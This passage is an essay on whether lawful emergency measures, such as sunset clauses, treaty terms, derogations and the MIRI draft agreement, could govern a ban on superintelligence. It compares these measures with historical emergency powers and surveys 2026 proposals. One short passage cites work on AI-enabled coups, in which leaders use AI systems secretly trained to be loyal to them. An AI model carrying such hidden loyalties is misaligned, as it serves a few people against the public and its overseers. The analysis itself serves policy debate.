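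Kemp's "stomp reflex" concerns how emergencies begin. *The 'Stomp Reflex'* (2021), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, summarises his view that politicians tend to seek more power in a crisis. A later CSER notice mentions the concern that strict rules from the Covid-19 pandemic could become normal. Both fears are reasonable, but they are not evidence of how often this happens.

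#### The cross-country evidence

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies*, tested whether emergency powers save lives in natural disasters. They used up to 1,511 observations from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, and counted only disasters that affected at least one person in a thousand. They scored each constitution from 0 to 1 on the government's emergency powers to dissolve parliament, suspend rights, and seize property or censor the media. They compared deaths, controlling for the number of people affected, income, type of government and region.

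More people died where constitutions granted more powers. A country with the full set would have about 2.2 times as many deaths as one with none (a coefficient of 0.807 on the logarithm of deaths). A more typical difference between countries, one standard deviation on the index, corresponds to about 16% more deaths. The power to suspend rights had the strongest link with deaths. Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to strengthen themselves.

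The study does not establish that explanation. Whether a government had declared an emergency made no significant difference to the result, which is unexpected if using the powers causes deaths. Countries that write sweeping powers into their constitutions may also be worse governed in ways the controls do not capture. Bjørnskov and Voigt report that rights suffer more where emergencies are easier to declare, but their main estimates for two indices of human rights are not statistically significant.

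*This time is different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) found that 99 governments, about half of all those in the world, had declared an emergency over Covid-19 by 10 May 2020. Bjørnskov and Voigt conclude that many used the pandemic as a pretext to restrict the media. They also summarise their earlier work on terrorism, which found that countries under a state of emergency were more likely to suffer further attacks.

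These findings are a warning about what governments do with extra powers, but they do not show how long governments keep them. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* is a little more encouraging about legal limits, as it identifies 115 of 853 emergency declarations (13%) as unlawful. If governments usually follow the formal rules, rules for ending an emergency are worth writing carefully.

#### Powers that stayed and powers that lapsed

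France declared a 12-day state of emergency after the terrorist attacks of November 2015. Parliament renewed it for two years, according to Johnson (2026) in *Permanent Emergency*, an article on a Temple University law journal's website. Just before the emergency expired, parliament made several of its powers permanent, including those to restrict movement without a warrant and to close places of worship. Israel has been under a state of emergency since 1948. Johnson blames constitutions that have detailed rules for starting an emergency but too few for ending one.

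Britain has a mixed record of ending temporary emergency powers. Parliament passed a temporary law against terrorism in 1974, after bombs in Birmingham pubs killed 21 people, and kept renewing or replacing it for a quarter of a century. According to Jadaliyya, an online magazine, the Terrorism Act 2000 rolled back some emergency powers in Northern Ireland but made many others permanent, even though the main conflict there had ended in 1998. The Coronavirus Act 2020 worked better. It had a two-year limit and required a House of Commons vote every six months, and most of its temporary powers had ended by March 2022.

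Britain's wartime identity cards are the closest parallel to a chip registry. The government introduced them in 1939, and by 1950 dozens of public bodies were using the register behind them. That December a motorist, Clarence Willcock, refused to show his card to a policeman. Judges upheld his conviction but criticised the police for using a wartime law in peacetime. The government scrapped the scheme in 1952, almost seven years after the war ended.

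Limits on technology have also loosened. The United States treated encryption as a weapon for export purposes until 1996. A 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors monitor former missile factories for 13 years, and the inspections ended on schedule in 2001.

Genetics offers the most hopeful example. In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause on some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The next year, scientists at the Asilomar conference in California replaced the pause with safety guidelines but still ruled out the most dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly infectious organisms. American officials turned the guidelines into rules for publicly funded research in 1976, then relaxed them as the experiments proved safer over the following years than many had feared. But the biologists learned this by doing experiments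 in secure laboratories, which is dependent learning on a small scale. AI researchers cannot count on being able to contain a superintelligence in a laboratory.

These cases do not give a figure for q, because people remember scandals better than powers that quietly expired, but they suggest that 0.2 is not absurdly high for surveillance powers. It may be too high for a ban on building superintelligence. Companies that expected to make trillions of dollars would press hard to repeal the ban, whereas few businesses lose that much from a power to detain suspects.

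### Expiry dates, reviews and conditions

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a fixed date unless legislators vote to renew it. The O'Neill Institute, a health law centre at Georgetown University, recommends such clauses for emergency declarations. The Washington Policy Center quotes the institute as saying that extending a declaration could then require action by other branches of government as well as the executive.

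Legislatures can renew temporary powers out of habit. The Patriot Act set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and extended the other two several times before they lapsed in 2020. Johnson recommends combining sunset clauses with stronger oversight by legislatures and courts, and cites Germany's constitution, which sets separate requirements for four kinds of emergency and requires legislative approval. Oversight also has to be genuine. France's highest administrative court promised the strictest scrutiny of emergency measures, but judges often applied a lower standard.

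The main objection to a sunset clause in a ban on superintelligence is that the ban might expire while the danger remains, for example because a deadlocked legislature fails to vote on renewing it. In the worked model, suppose that a sunset clause removes the 20% chance of a permanent ban but creates some chance that the ban lapses before anyone has learned anything and developers build at once. The acceptable chance of an early lapse falls as the possible disaster gets worse. The clause is worth having only if that chance is below 18% at L = 1,000, or below 1.8% at L = 10,000.

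Legislators can avoid this choice by setting different time limits for different powers. Powers that mainly threaten individuals, such as searches and compulsory interviews, could expire after a year or two. The prohibition could last longer and, if legislators did not renew it, give way to mandatory licensing, so that developers would still be regulated.

Scheduled reviews are less likely than automatic expiry dates to let a measure lapse by accident, but they are easier to ignore. The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end each national emergency, and for decades Congress almost never did. Presidents routinely renew emergencies each year. The one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force in 2025. A review has more effect if the reviewers must publish new evidence and then vote on it.

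Formally declaring an emergency also makes it easier to end. Greene (2020) argues that the real danger of emergency powers is their tendency to become permanent, and that this danger grows when governments use them without declaring an emergency. A ban on superintelligence would probably be an ordinary statute or treaty, with no emergency declaration to revoke, so its drafters would have to specify in the text how it ends.

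A law banning superintelligence could state the conditions for lifting the ban. The ban's end would then depend on the danger instead of a fixed date, but the conditions must be achievable and verifiable. The O'Neill Institute warned against keeping pandemic emergencies in place until Covid-19 had completely disappeared. Requiring proof that superintelligence carries no risk would set a similarly unachievable condition. The Sanders–Casar bill would end its pause on advanced AI once a new department has written safety rules. This condition is modest, but a slow or underfunded department could prolong the pause indefinitely.

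### How the MIRI halt would end

The MIRI draft agreement has unlimited duration under Article XV. Scher and colleagues intend it to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades. They point out that unlimited duration is common in arms control and does not make a treaty permanent. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty also had unlimited duration, but the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations, and Russia said in 2025 that it would no longer observe the treaty's limits.

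A halt ends badly if the treaty collapses because its members distrust each other, since that is when they are most likely to race, whatever researchers have learned about safety by then. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may have to choose between the risk that a secret project succeeds and the risk of leaving the agreement and building a superintelligence themselves.

The agreement's review conferences come every three years, compared with every five under the NPT, and Scher and colleagues say even three may be too long for a field that changes so quickly. The timetable is sensible, but the conference has no power to end or relax the halt. The United States and China each have a veto, so either could keep the halt in place even if every other country thought it had served its purpose. A government that was behind in AI would have an obvious reason to do so. The veto also lowers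 the risk that the halt ends too early, which raises q in the model.

Under Article XIII, the technical body may test models that developers train within the limits and use the results to judge whether the limits need to change. It may publish detailed findings if its head thinks this could reduce the risk of extinction. It would be better to require publication unless the details were dangerous, because outsiders could then see whether the case for the halt was getting stronger or weaker.

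The proposed conditions for lifting the halt appear in the paper that accompanies the draft, and Article XV does not include them. Scher and colleagues leave the details open but suggest four:

- Alignment researchers have a record, over several years, of solving problems in their field.
- Experts agree that methods for aligning a superintelligence work.
- Strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous AI.
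- A cautious, globally monitored project carries out the development.

Governments could check the last two conditions fairly directly. The first two are harder to check, because researchers would have to build their track record on weaker systems, and some experts will probably always disagree. Drafters could specify how many years are enough, which problems count, and who decides whether experts agree. An independent scientific panel could report on each condition at every review conference, and the Council could be required to give public reasons for rejecting the panel's advice.

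Scher and colleagues add that leaders may want solutions to unemployment, concentrated power, geopolitical instability and misuse. These are serious problems, but no government has ever solved unemployment or rivalry between great powers. If solving them became a condition for lifting the halt, anyone who wanted to keep it could always point to a problem that remained unsolved. It would be safer to let these problems shape how countries use a superintelligence than to make the end of the halt depend on solving them.

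The draft could take a better rule on duration from the NPT, which inspired much of it. The NPT's negotiators gave the treaty a first term of 25 years, after which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend it, and in 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely. A superintelligence agreement could have a first term of ten years and let all its members vote on each extension. If a vote to extend failed, strict international licensing could replace the halt, with inspections still in place.

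## Whether lawful measures can be drastic enough

People who want to stop superintelligence by lawful means face a dilemma. If the danger is as great and near as they believe, treaties and statutes may come too late or stop too little. But a law fast and harsh enough to work might require so much surveillance and force that it would create a tyranny. A 2025 essay in New Humanist focuses on the fear of tyranny, imagining a future panic in which AI experts dismiss public debate, judicial review and expiry dates as luxuries, on the grounds that nobody can appeal against extinction.

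Law could fall short in speed, reach or severity, and its record on each is very different.

### Speed

Kaufmyn fears extinction within one to three years, and Hubinger estimates a chance of over 10% within a decade. The main treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons each took more than a decade to come into force.

| Measure | Starting point | In force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Ireland's first UN proposal, October 1958 | March 1970 | 11 years |
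| Chemical Weapons Convention | Working group in Geneva, March 1980 | April 1997 | 17 years |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | First negotiating session, December 1986 | January 1989 | 2 years |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Final talks in Moscow, July 1963 | October 1963 | 3 months |
| Security Council Resolution 1540 | President Bush's proposal, September 2003 | April 2004 | 7 months |
| Security Council Resolution 1373 | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 28 September 2001 | 17 days |
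| Britain's Emergency Powers (Defence) Act 1940 | Bill introduced on 22 May 1940 | The same day | Hours |

These starting points make the quicker treaties look faster than they were. Chemists had warned in 1974 that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol at first only required countries to halve their use of CFCs. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been discussing a ban on nuclear tests since 1958, and the treaty they eventually signed still allowed underground tests.

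The test ban moved quickly at the end because only three governments had to agree, and each could detect the others' explosions in the atmosphere from far away. The United States and China could also start an AI agreement by themselves, but each would probably need inspectors inside the other's data centres.

States can also apply a treaty provisionally before they ratify it. In September 2013 the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons. Within two weeks Syria had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Security Council had made the plan binding. By the following June, ships had taken away the chemicals Syria had declared. But Syria had not given up its whole stockpile, and its air force dropped sarin again in 2017.

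Security Council resolutions need no ratification. Resolution 1373 ordered all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets, and some lawyers complained that the Council's fifteen members had legislated for the whole world. But the Council relies on national parliaments to pass the laws it demands, and many countries still had gaps in the laws required by Resolution 1540 nearly two decades after it was adopted. A cap on AI training imposed in this way would legally bind every country at once, but it would restrain a defiant country only if somebody enforced it.

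National legislatures can act fastest of all. In May 1940, two days after German tanks reached the Channel, the British Parliament took a single day to give the government power over all persons and property. Governments are therefore slow mostly because people disagree about whether to act, not because of legal procedure, and skipping the procedure saves time only by excluding those who disagree.

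### Reach

A fast national law achieves little if developers abroad carry on. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky recalls raising this problem with the supporters of a proposed national halt to new data centres, who later added a ban on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules.

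Export controls can extend a national law's effect far beyond the country's borders, because a few firms supply most of the world's advanced chips and the machines that make them. The Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. This supply chain uses American technology, and in October 2022 the United States used that fact to bar even foreign factories from making advanced AI chips for China without a licence. The rules took effect within weeks. They hampered Chinese developers but did not stop them, and smugglers got some chips through.

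The Montreal Protocol also used trade to influence countries that had not joined. Its members stopped importing the banned gases from those countries and later stopped exporting the gases to them. Rich members paid poorer ones to switch to other chemicals, and by 2009 every UN member had joined. A treaty banning superintelligence could copy this method by having its members sell chips only to each other. It would have less to offer in return, because superintelligence has no substitute as CFCs did, although countries could keep using today's AI.

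Trade pressure is least likely to work on a nuclear-armed state that is already isolated. Yudkowsky imagines North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs, stealing chips and building an unmonitored data centre. He would have diplomats tell North Korea's leaders that their actions terrify the United States and China, and that conventional weapons will destroy the site unless they shut it down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, because it would not survive the exchange.

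He may be right about North Korea, but the same threat against Russia would be far more dangerous, and Russia could veto any Security Council resolution authorising it. This is the most serious limit on what lawful measures can do. Unlawful measures do not remove it, because a secret or unauthorised strike on Russia would carry the same risk of nuclear war.

### Severity

Democracies have lawfully imposed much heavier burdens than a research ban. The United States drafted about ten million men for the Second World War. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1918 that conscription did not violate the Constitution's ban on involuntary servitude.

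Governments have also shut down whole industries. American factories made almost no new cars for civilians between February 1942 and the summer of 1945. In October 1942 officials closed most American gold mines so that miners could do other work, and in 1958 the Supreme Court held that the government owed the mine owners no compensation. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, only the federal government could own fissile material in the United States until 1964. The monitored chip facilities in the MIRI draft agreement would be milder than this, since owners could keep their chips.

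The Covid-19 lockdowns restricted more people than any of these measures. In April 2020 governments were ordering or advising about half the world's population to stay at home. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court later found that the night-time curfews and limits on private gatherings imposed in spring 2021 were proportionate.

A research ban would directly restrict perhaps tens of thousands of people and would not send any of them to war. Its penalties could be harsh, but measures this severe can be lawful. However, the wartime measures and lockdowns ended after a few years, and the ban might last for decades.

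Drastic measures can also be lawful and still unjust. During the Second World War the American government interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens, and in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944) the Supreme Court upheld the order that had removed them from their homes. Congress compensated the survivors in 1988. The American constitutional lawyer Ackerman (2004) points out that Hugo Black, one of the Court's great defenders of civil liberties, wrote the opinion. If fear of Japan could lead a judge like Black to uphold such an order, fear of a superintelligence could lead other judges to uphold similarly unjust measures.

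#### Suspending human rights

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights anticipates such moments. Article 4 lets a state suspend some of its obligations, which lawyers call derogation, under several conditions:

- A public emergency "threatens the life of the nation", and the state has officially proclaimed it.
- The measures go no further than the situation strictly requires.
- They do not discriminate solely on grounds of race, colour, sex, language, religion or social origin.
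- They are consistent with the state's other duties under international law.
- The state promptly tells the other parties which rights it has suspended and why.

Even in an emergency, Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights does not permit arbitrary killing, torture, slavery, retroactive criminal punishment or the suppression of thought and conscience. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, added in 2001 that states must also preserve the basic elements of a fair trial. Governments may suspend freedom of movement, assembly and expression, including the freedom to publish research.

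An imminent superintelligence that could kill everyone would threaten the life of the nation more literally than most emergencies governments have declared. It is less clear whether a forecast of one is enough. European judges, applying a similar rule, have required the emergency to be actual or imminent. In 2004 Britain's highest court accepted that terrorism met this standard, though it had not yet caused mass deaths in the country. The court still ruled against the indefinite detention of foreign suspects, because the government did not detain British suspects who posed the same danger.

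Duration is a bigger obstacle. The Human Rights Committee says derogations must be exceptional and temporary, and a halt that lasts for decades is neither. But a government may not need to derogate, because Article 19 of the Covenant already permits restrictions on expression that are set out in law and necessary for national security or public order. A narrow research ban could rest on ordinary law. Derogation could then be kept for short, drastic steps such as emergency curfews or searches, though it would not excuse killing the staff of a foreign data centre.

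### Four theories of emergency

Legal theorists disagree about whether law can govern an emergency. Carl Schmitt, a German lawyer who joined the Nazi party in 1933, gave the most extreme answer. He wrote in 1922 that "sovereign is he who decides on the exception". He argued that no statute can describe every emergency in advance, so somebody must decide when one exists and what to do about it, and that person holds the real power regardless of the constitution.

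Schmitt identified a real problem. Legislators can't list every way in which a training run might go wrong, and officials might have hours to act. But the person who decides need not be free of all limits. In the Roman Republic, the two consuls could appoint a dictator when the Senate asked for one, but neither could appoint himself, and the dictator served for at most six months. Ackerman counts about ninety dictators over three centuries, none of whom overstayed.

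The Roman separation of roles would improve the MIRI draft agreement. Under Article III, the head of the technical body both decides whether waiting would be dangerous and changes the training limits. The agreement could give the first decision to someone else.

#### Open illegality

The lawyer Oren Gross (2003) argues in *Chaos and Rules* that emergency powers written into law tend to spread into normal life, because governments cannot keep emergencies and normal times apart. Under his "extra-legal measures" model, an official who sincerely believes that breaking the law is necessary may do so, provided they publicly admit it. The public then decides whether to punish the official or approve the act. Officials have a reason to hesitate because they cannot know the verdict beforehand.

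Lincoln suspended the right to challenge detention in court at the start of the American Civil War, defended the decision before Congress that July, and won Congress's approval in 1863. A president who unlawfully shut down an American AI laboratory could submit to judgement in the same way. This approach would not permit covert sabotage, because a saboteur hides the act from those who would judge it.

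In *Extra-Positive Legal Measures*, McCardle (2022) objects that later public approval leaves victims without a secure judgment that the state wronged them. McCardle would still let officials depart from a statute, but only if a court found they had acted consistently with fundamental constitutional principles.

Gross's model has two further weaknesses when the feared harm is extinction. If the action works, nobody can tell whether it was needed, so the public would judge the official's sincerity more than the danger. And the people hurt by a strike abroad would have no say in the verdict.

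#### Majorities that have to grow

Ackerman thinks open lawlessness might escalate, because officials could stir up fear to keep their powers. He would let the executive act alone for a week, or two if the legislature is not sitting. After that, an emergency would continue only if legislators keep approving it by increasing majorities: a simple majority for about two months, 60% for the next two, 70% for two more and 80% from then on. Opposition parties would hold most seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, with access to all the government's documents.

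This scheme is meant to keep emergency powers from becoming permanent, as they tend to do. After about six months, 21 of 100 senators could end the emergency, and a government that expects to need opposition votes will probably use its powers more gently.

Ackerman designed the scheme for terrorism, which he did not consider a threat to the survival of Western democracies. He expected panic after an attack to fade, but a risk from superintelligence might stay the same or grow for years. If the ban depended on an 80% vote, a fifth of the legislature could lift it while the danger remained. The scheme suits powers to detain people or search laboratories without a warrant much better than the ban.

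#### Legality throughout

The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus rejects the idea that emergencies lie outside the law. In *The Constitution of Law*, he describes the rule of law as a project that judges, legislators and the executive share, and holds that it can continue under great stress. On this view, if ordinary courts are too slow or lack the expertise, legislators should create a special tribunal that can see secret evidence and understand it.

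He objects to Gross's model because it creates a legal "black hole", where officials act without any legal authority. He worries even more about "grey holes", where a person has some procedural rights but too few to restrain the government. An example would be a hearing about a secret research category before officials who need not explain their decision.

Vermeule (2009), in *Our Schmittian Administrative Law*, replies that American law is full of both black holes and grey holes and that eliminating them is impracticable. Even if that is true of American law as a whole, the drafters of a new AI law can choose how many to put in it. The emergency shutdown of a data centre, for example, can involve a judge by telephone and a hearing the following week. Dyzenhaus's approach is therefore the best default. Gross's is more useful in a case that no drafter foresaw, though McCardle's requirement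 of a court ruling makes it safer.

### Whether safety outranks democracy

Climate scholars have argued about whether an existential danger can justify suspending democracy. Mittiga (2021), in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, distinguishes two levels of legitimacy. A government has "foundational" legitimacy if it can keep its citizens safe, now and in future. It has "contingent" legitimacy if it uses power in ways that people find acceptable, which today usually means democratically and with respect for rights. The two rarely conflict in good times, but Mittiga puts safety first whenever they conflict, because people must survive in order to live well.

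Climate change might be such a case. Voters have defeated even modest carbon taxes, and free speech protects campaigns that deny the science. Mittiga concludes that legitimacy may at some point require authoritarian measures, and presents this as a warning to act before then. Any such measure would have to be necessary, likely to succeed and no broader than needed to address the crisis.

The argument applies at least as well to superintelligence, because extinction would leave no democracy to restore. But it is weaker for AI in one respect, because Mittiga can appeal to broad scientific agreement about warming, while AI experts disagree widely about the risk of extinction. A leader who suspended elections to prevent extinction would be overriding voters on a question of fact that experts have not settled.

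In *Crise climática*, the Portuguese edition of their essay, Lazar and Wallace (2025) reply by distinguishing a crisis from an emergency. Anyone can call a grave situation a crisis. In law, an emergency exists when the proper authority finds that normal lawmaking cannot cope, which requires the danger to be sudden and temporary as well as urgent. Climate change is urgent, but there is time to pass laws. People who want emergency powers to deal with it therefore believe that democracies could act but will not, which Lazar and Wallace regard as a rejection of democracy. They also recall that leaders of Germany's Weimar Republic governed by emergency decree so often that Hitler's use of the same powers in 1933 seemed less of a break with past practice.

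In *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*, Mittiga (2025) supposes that scientists find an asteroid that will probably hit Earth by the end of the century, and that only sweeping action, starting now and lasting for decades, can prevent disaster. Mittiga thinks this is plainly an emergency that could justify special legal powers, even though the danger is neither sudden nor temporary.

The asteroid example shows that a slow danger can require drastic action, but a legislature would have decades to vote for rockets and taxes, so the action would not have to bypass it. A superintelligence might arrive much sooner, but the record of how quickly legislatures have acted suggests that even a few weeks is enough time to legislate. Only the last stage, in which officials find a dangerous training run already under way, is sudden enough to count as an emergency under Lazar and Wallace's definition.

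If the legislature hears all the evidence and still refuses to act, Lazar and Wallace would accept its decision and keep arguing. Mittiga now looks to disruptive protest and citizens' assemblies with legal authority, which could produce stricter and more democratic measures. Accepting the vote would be a terrible mistake if everyone died as a result. But giving someone the power to override it would help only if that person judged the danger correctly, and there is little reason to expect this. Neither side in the climate debate thinks authoritarian governments handle slow dangers better. Wallace, writing in Good Authority's *Can democracy solve the climate crisis*, says their record is if anything worse, while Mittiga thinks the evidence favours neither system.

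### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) gives the strongest reason to think that survival might require something close to tyranny. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back.

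Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". In reality a nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only a large organisation can make. If anyone could build one from glass, metal and a battery, a few of the world's billions of people would use it, and cities could not survive. Ordinary policing catches most criminals after the crime, which is too late when one crime kills a million people. Bostrom concludes that a world with such a technology would need extremely effective preventive policing, which he illustrates with a "freedom tag", and that some other black balls would require strong global governance.

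Superintelligence is not an easy nuke yet, because the largest training runs need enormous data centres, but it could become one. The MIRI draft agreement leaves clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. At 40% of peak speed, such a cluster performs about 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second and would take five years to reach the cap of 10^24 operations. After five years of algorithmic progress at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, it could get the same result in about a week. A superintelligence would probably need far more than 10^24 operations today, but better algorithms would reduce that figure by the same factor.

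This is why Scher and colleagues want a research ban as well as a cap. If the ban failed to slow improvements in algorithms, governments would have to choose between letting the danger return and monitoring ever smaller computers. Peter Thiel, an investor in several AI companies, has attacked proposals to govern computing power as a blueprint for totalitarianism that could extend to every keystroke. This exaggerates what the present proposals contain, but it fairly describes where they could lead if algorithms kept improving and nobody was willing to stop. According to New Humanist, a 2024 report in favour of such governance itself warned that it could infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian governments.

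#### The nuclear precedent

Yudkowsky answers that some people made the same prediction in the 1940s and 1950s, when they thought that only a world dictatorship could stop every country from acquiring nuclear weapons. Governments slowed the spread of these weapons without one, and ordinary people never had to obey the International Atomic Energy Agency in their daily lives. He adds that, for nearly everyone, a rule against smuggling chips and spending billions of dollars on an illegal data centre adds very little to the list of things they must not do.

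The history of nuclear controls supports his point about freedom. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Inspectors visit reactors and enrichment plants rather than people's homes.

The NPT gives less support on safety. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all built nuclear weapons after negotiations on the treaty began, and the world survived. Yudkowsky himself believes it would not survive even one superintelligence. A ban therefore has to be much more reliable than the NPT, which usually means restricting some freedom. Few companies produce chips, which makes them easier to control than uranium, but millions are already in use for legitimate work, which makes them harder to control.

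The nuclear precedent shows that a ban can begin without being tyrannical. Whether it could stay limited for decades depends mostly on how algorithms develop, and nuclear history is little guide to that.

#### Democracy after superintelligence

Supporters of a ban can also argue that democracy would not survive without one. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought argue that advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work of all three. A head of government or a company's chief executive could then seize power with very few human accomplices, perhaps by using AI systems secretly trained to be loyal to them. Scher and colleagues have a similar fear.

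This makes the comparison fairer, because a ban's threat to freedom must be weighed against the threat from uncontrolled development, but it does not show that the ban is safer. Officials who control all the world's large chip clusters would have the means to build a superintelligence for themselves, and the rest of the world would rely on the United States and China to watch each other. The argument also supports milder measures, such as laws that forbid secret loyalties in AI systems and require outside inspection.

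### What governments and companies propose

In late 2026, nobody in power is close to making the law tyrannical, which is the second half of the dilemma. Apart from the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the main American proposals would regulate or slow the development of stronger AI, and most would not bind anyone yet.

The weakest measure is already in effect. President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The name is misleading because the administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* in November. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are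 due by 31 January 2027. These voluntary commitments could reveal a dangerous project, but they don't limit training or give anyone the power to stop the project.

Dario Amodei would give the government that power. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he outlined a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the laboratories. Officials could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Of the seven example measures, this is closest to the licence with mandatory testing. It would bind only American companies, and the wait would be a delay rather than a ban. Amodei opposes a general pause. According to *AI leaders beg*, an Axios article from December, the presidential adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that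 established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed something that looks more like a cap. The Next Web reported in November, in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, that they want laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. But the limits would rise over time, and unless someone independent judged the safeguards, each company would probably have a strong interest in finding its own adequate.

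Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. If he is right, a limit based on it would be as clear as the rule of law requires but would often miss dangerous models.

None of these American plans would apply to China, and every serious ban requires China's participation. In September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI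 arms race has a new front*. Voice of America reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a further agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

The talks have produced no limit on training, no inspectors and no treaty text, so they fall short of the MIRI draft agreement. They are perhaps closer to where the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were in 1958, when they began discussing a nuclear test ban. Those governments needed five years and the fright of the Cuban missile crisis to agree on a partial ban.
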